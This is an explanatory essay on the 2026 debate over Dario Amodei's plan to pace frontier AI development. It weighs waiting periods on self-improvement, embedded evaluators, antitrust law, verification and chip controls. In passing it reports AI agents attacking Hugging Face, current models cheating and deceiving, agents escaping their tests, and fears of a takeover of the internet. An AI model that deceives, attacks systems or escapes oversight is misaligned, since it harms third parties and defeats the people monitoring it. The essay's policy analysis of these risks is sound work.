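| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and reports of serious incidents | Published Risk Reports |
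| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power for regulators to block training, internal use or release | Let METR review some of its Risk Reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Gave six METR researchers such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except in safety work | Introduced a 14-day wait |
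| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks |

Amodei wants the speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

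How much a wait delays research depends on how much the new model would have sped it up. If the model would speed up research by 20 percent, researchers do in 90 days without it what they could have done in 75 days with it, so the wait delays them by 15 days. If the model would double the speed of research, the delay is 45 days. The rule therefore slows developers most when AI is accelerating research most. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", and even at 45 days each, gaining one year would take eight waits. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by between two and seven days in the same examples.

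Most of the extra time would therefore have to come from the capability thresholds. Amodei proposed no values for these and would let a qualified agency set them.

He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, although an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that states should have this freedom and that companies should remain liable for harm.

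### Is capability outrunning safety work?

Amodei bases this claim on AI's faster progress since the summer and on the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accepts that the attack happened but rejects Amodei's conclusion. OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards for the test. Amodei predicts that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, but does not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The criticism is fair, and the forecast will be easy to check because it covers March to September 2027.

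The case for pacing can be made without the forecast, because METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. The claim that safety research is falling behind has weaker support. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how quickly it is advancing, so the claim rests on the judgement of safety researchers.

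David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the market will close any gap. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argues that customers already punish unpredictable models and that a damaging cyberattack would expose a developer to enormous liability. One sign of this is that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said his company was rapidly increasing the share of its efforts devoted to alignment, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

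But Hugging Face was not the customer OpenAI was building those models for. The New Indian Express argues that customers' choices do not penalize a developer for harming third parties. Liability can penalize the developer, but only after the harm has happened.

### What developers would do with the time

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses Amodei has in mind for the extra time: running the companies' operations more carefully, improving alignment, testing models for longer and studying what happens inside them. Anthropic's thousands of recent security fixes suggest that more staff and time directly help at least some safety work. But fixing security problems is a familiar kind of engineering, so the fixes are weak evidence of how much a year would help with alignment.

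Amodei's comparison with bacteria can also be used to argue against him. If it was too early in 2023 to learn from weak models, it may be too early in 2026 to learn how to control systems far beyond today's. He answers that current models already cheat, deceive and attack, so researchers have real failures to study. That is a good reason to expect progress on those failures, but no one knows whether the lessons will apply to much stronger systems. This matters because, in Gan's model, delay is useful only if developers learn from it.

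Developers could accumulate compute during a pause in training. If they kept buying chips for a year and their stocks grew to 2.5 times their original size, in line with recent chip sales, a training run that would have taken five months before the pause would take two months after it. Researchers could also develop better methods in that time. Capability might jump when training resumed, which would cancel some of the delay and leave testers with a larger change to assess at once.

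Developers could use the extra chips to serve customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, suggests that a government could require companies to spend all of their compute on running models during a temporary pause. That would be fairly simple to enforce, and customers would benefit. But developers would still have the chips when the pause ended, so a government would also need a rule for how quickly training could resume. Capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers to limits on compute, would help here because a developer with more chips would still face the same threshold.

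### Slowing down alone or together

Sacks answered the call for pacing with "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is growing, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models are frightening enough. He thought demanding new regulation first would look like blackmail.

Anthropic, a leading developer, did slow down on its own in November, which partly proves him right. But Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. A company that waited six months could easily fall to third place.

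According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks also told CBS News, "If we just pause all development, they [China] will race ahead." If Anthropic and OpenAI really are the most advanced developers, a long voluntary halt by both would also risk letting China race ahead. His two positions are compatible only if he expects any voluntary slowdown to be small.

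AI companies that agree to slow development together risk violating American competition law. Under the Sherman Act, courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a pact to slow capability development could be treated this way. A safety motive may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to prevent competitive bidding to protect public safety.

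According to Holland & Knight, courts would view companies much more favourably if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but this would not slow the race. A law that protects joint research offers only partial protection, so Amodei suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust rules. Sacks called this asking for permission to form a cartel. Direct regulation, which Amodei emphasised in November, avoids much of the antitrust difficulty because companies that obey a government limit do not need to agree on one themselves.

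### Can anyone verify a slowdown?

The signers of the July letter admitted that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development. Amodei's model for an international limit on that pace is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a successor model or answering users' questions. It adds that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

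Embedded evaluators can observe things that satellites can't, but they still struggle to measure the rate of progress, as the wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much easier to check than a limit on that rate. Evaluators need to know when a developer finished training a model and which projects have used it since.

His critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Sacks said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* traces part of METR's funding to Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator.

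METR judged Anthropic's August report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, so its work so far does not appear to favour the company. The arrangement is still weaker than the bank supervision Amodei cites as a precedent, because bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators and can remove sensitive material from their reports. Having a government agency employ the evaluators would answer most of this criticism within one country, but nobody has proposed a convincing way to place them in Chinese laboratories.

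### Would the rules protect the leaders?

In August 2026 Sacks objected to a proposed industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. He said it would test models before release and called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would slow companies down "horribly", hand victory to China and become "pure regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of its regulator and uses the rules for its own benefit. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business stopped the proposal by telephoning Trump.

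Il Foglio explains how a company could profit from such rules. Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators, so a government mandate would raise its competitors' costs but not its own. The economist Bruce Yandle called a related pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists", because both preachers and illegal liquor sellers gained when American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Il Foglio sees Amodei as both Baptist and bootlegger.

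Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the claim that his rules would crush start-ups. But the exemption would not help a company that grows into a frontier developer and then faces rules written for firms with many lawyers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but does not discuss how to align the officials who would control it.

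The parts of the plan favour different companies. Audits cost roughly the same for every frontier developer, so they burden the smallest most. The 60 to 90-day wait most burdens whichever company has just built a much stronger model, and a leader writing rules to protect itself would probably leave it out. The New Indian Express also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a government that is punishing a company is not usually captured by it. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology executives, accepts that there is a race to the bottom but objects to letting Amodei lead the response. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race while it prepared to sell shares. An elected government could meet his objection by setting the limits without giving the companies a veto.

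### The case for going faster

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for speed in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that people have used intelligence to create almost everything good in modern life, and that AI can give them much more intelligence to use. He described AI as code that people own and control, with no goals or wish to kill anyone. He wrote that existing laws cover most crimes people could commit with AI, and that governments and companies should use it to strengthen their defences. He thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate the technology, so he wanted companies to build as fast as they can and governments not to shield any of them from competition.

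That October he added in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If AI can find cures, each year of delay leads to the deaths of people who would have been treated that year. These people have no lobby because nobody can identify them in advance.

Some defenders of speed in 2026 no longer argue that AI is easy to control, now that agents have escaped their tests. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." On this view, safety is the builder's job, and a builder that fails should pay damages or leave the field to someone more competent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord that safety "is how trust is earned", so a company that wants customers has to provide it. Regulators have no such incentive, and Sacks warned that the US agencies for aviation and medicines take years to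 approve new products.

Trump refused to slow down mainly because he wants to stay ahead of China. He also says the industry is already regulated enough, and he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The question suggests that he, like Sacks, doubts their sincerity.

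The lost benefits are the hardest of these points for supporters of pacing to dismiss, and Amodei acknowledges them. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a slowdown need not stop progress. By METR's estimate, halving Anthropic's current speed would return it to roughly its pace in 2024 and 2025. Hospitals and laboratories would also keep finding uses for existing models.

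Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take a position between the two camps. They work at the Institute for Progress, which generally favours faster innovation, and think that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly". They still want the government to prepare now for a possible slowdown, through measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Since both sides expect large benefits from AI, they disagree mainly about the chance of disaster. Almost any delay is a waste if that chance is close to zero, but if it is above 10 percent within a decade, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic believes, a year's delay that noticeably reduces it could save far more lives than are lost by waiting.

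### The case for stopping

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the July letter decent by the standards of 2024. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he complained that the signers understated the problem. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also saw little point in using the extra time for "security measures", because he does not expect human security to contain a machine that can make itself more intelligent.

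On this view, pacing works only if researchers learn to control superintelligent AI before someone builds it. If they don't, the extra year or two only postpones the disaster. A ban would require them to learn this first, with no deadline. Bengio signed a statement in October 2025 that called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

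Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. When Amodei published his November principles, Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. AI safety experts also argued that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Mowshowitz supports many of the proposals but thinks the safety standard Anthropic wants to lead the industry towards is still "woefully inadequate".

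Inspectors can check that AI development has stopped more easily than they can check how fast it is going. The AI Futures Project puts a temporary pause first among its four options because a pause is the simplest. A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to legislate, because lawmakers have to define something that does not exist yet and decide which of today's systems are steps towards it.

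Amodei rejects both a pause and a ban as "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Supporters of a ban can answer that this leaves the decision with a company that has strong incentives not to change its mind. Their answer on China is weaker, because the United States would be more certain to lose its lead under a ban that bound only American companies than under pacing. They therefore need an international agreement even more than Amodei does.

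The two camps want some of the same preparations. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, and that either would require trust and infrastructure that do not exist yet.

### Why slower development comes with chip controls

Amodei wants American developers to slow down and Chinese developers to have fewer chips. He wrote that keeping democracies' lead as large as possible would provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. If a slowdown can last only as long as the lead, extending the lead allows a longer slowdown. In *2028 AI leadership*, published in May, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for China to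 catch up. Amodei now supports three bills in Congress to tighten chip controls.

The combination also answers Sacks and Trump's shared objection that China would overtake a slower America. A politician who fears this may accept the slowdown if China has to slow down too.

However, Amodei's plan makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-sided race in which the country that is behind stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs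 on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) likewise thinks that China must become "properly scared" of AI. Chip controls might allow time for that to happen, but Amodei's plan would be more convincing in Beijing if it listed the controls the United States would relax in return for a slowdown that inspectors could verify.

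### What had happened by December

The six METR researchers started work as embedded evaluators at Anthropic in mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. In his endorsement, Musk said only "Dario is right" and proposed no policy.

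Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay are also real, but Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and the company can end them at any time. No law requires other developers to do the same, and the leading developers have not announced a common limit on capability or speed.

Governments have done less. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety but did not name its members or explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amodei's principles may find more support in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, though Trump could veto any bill. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not itself slow development, but the two governments would need a channel like it to enforce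 a speed limit.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone training again if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January.
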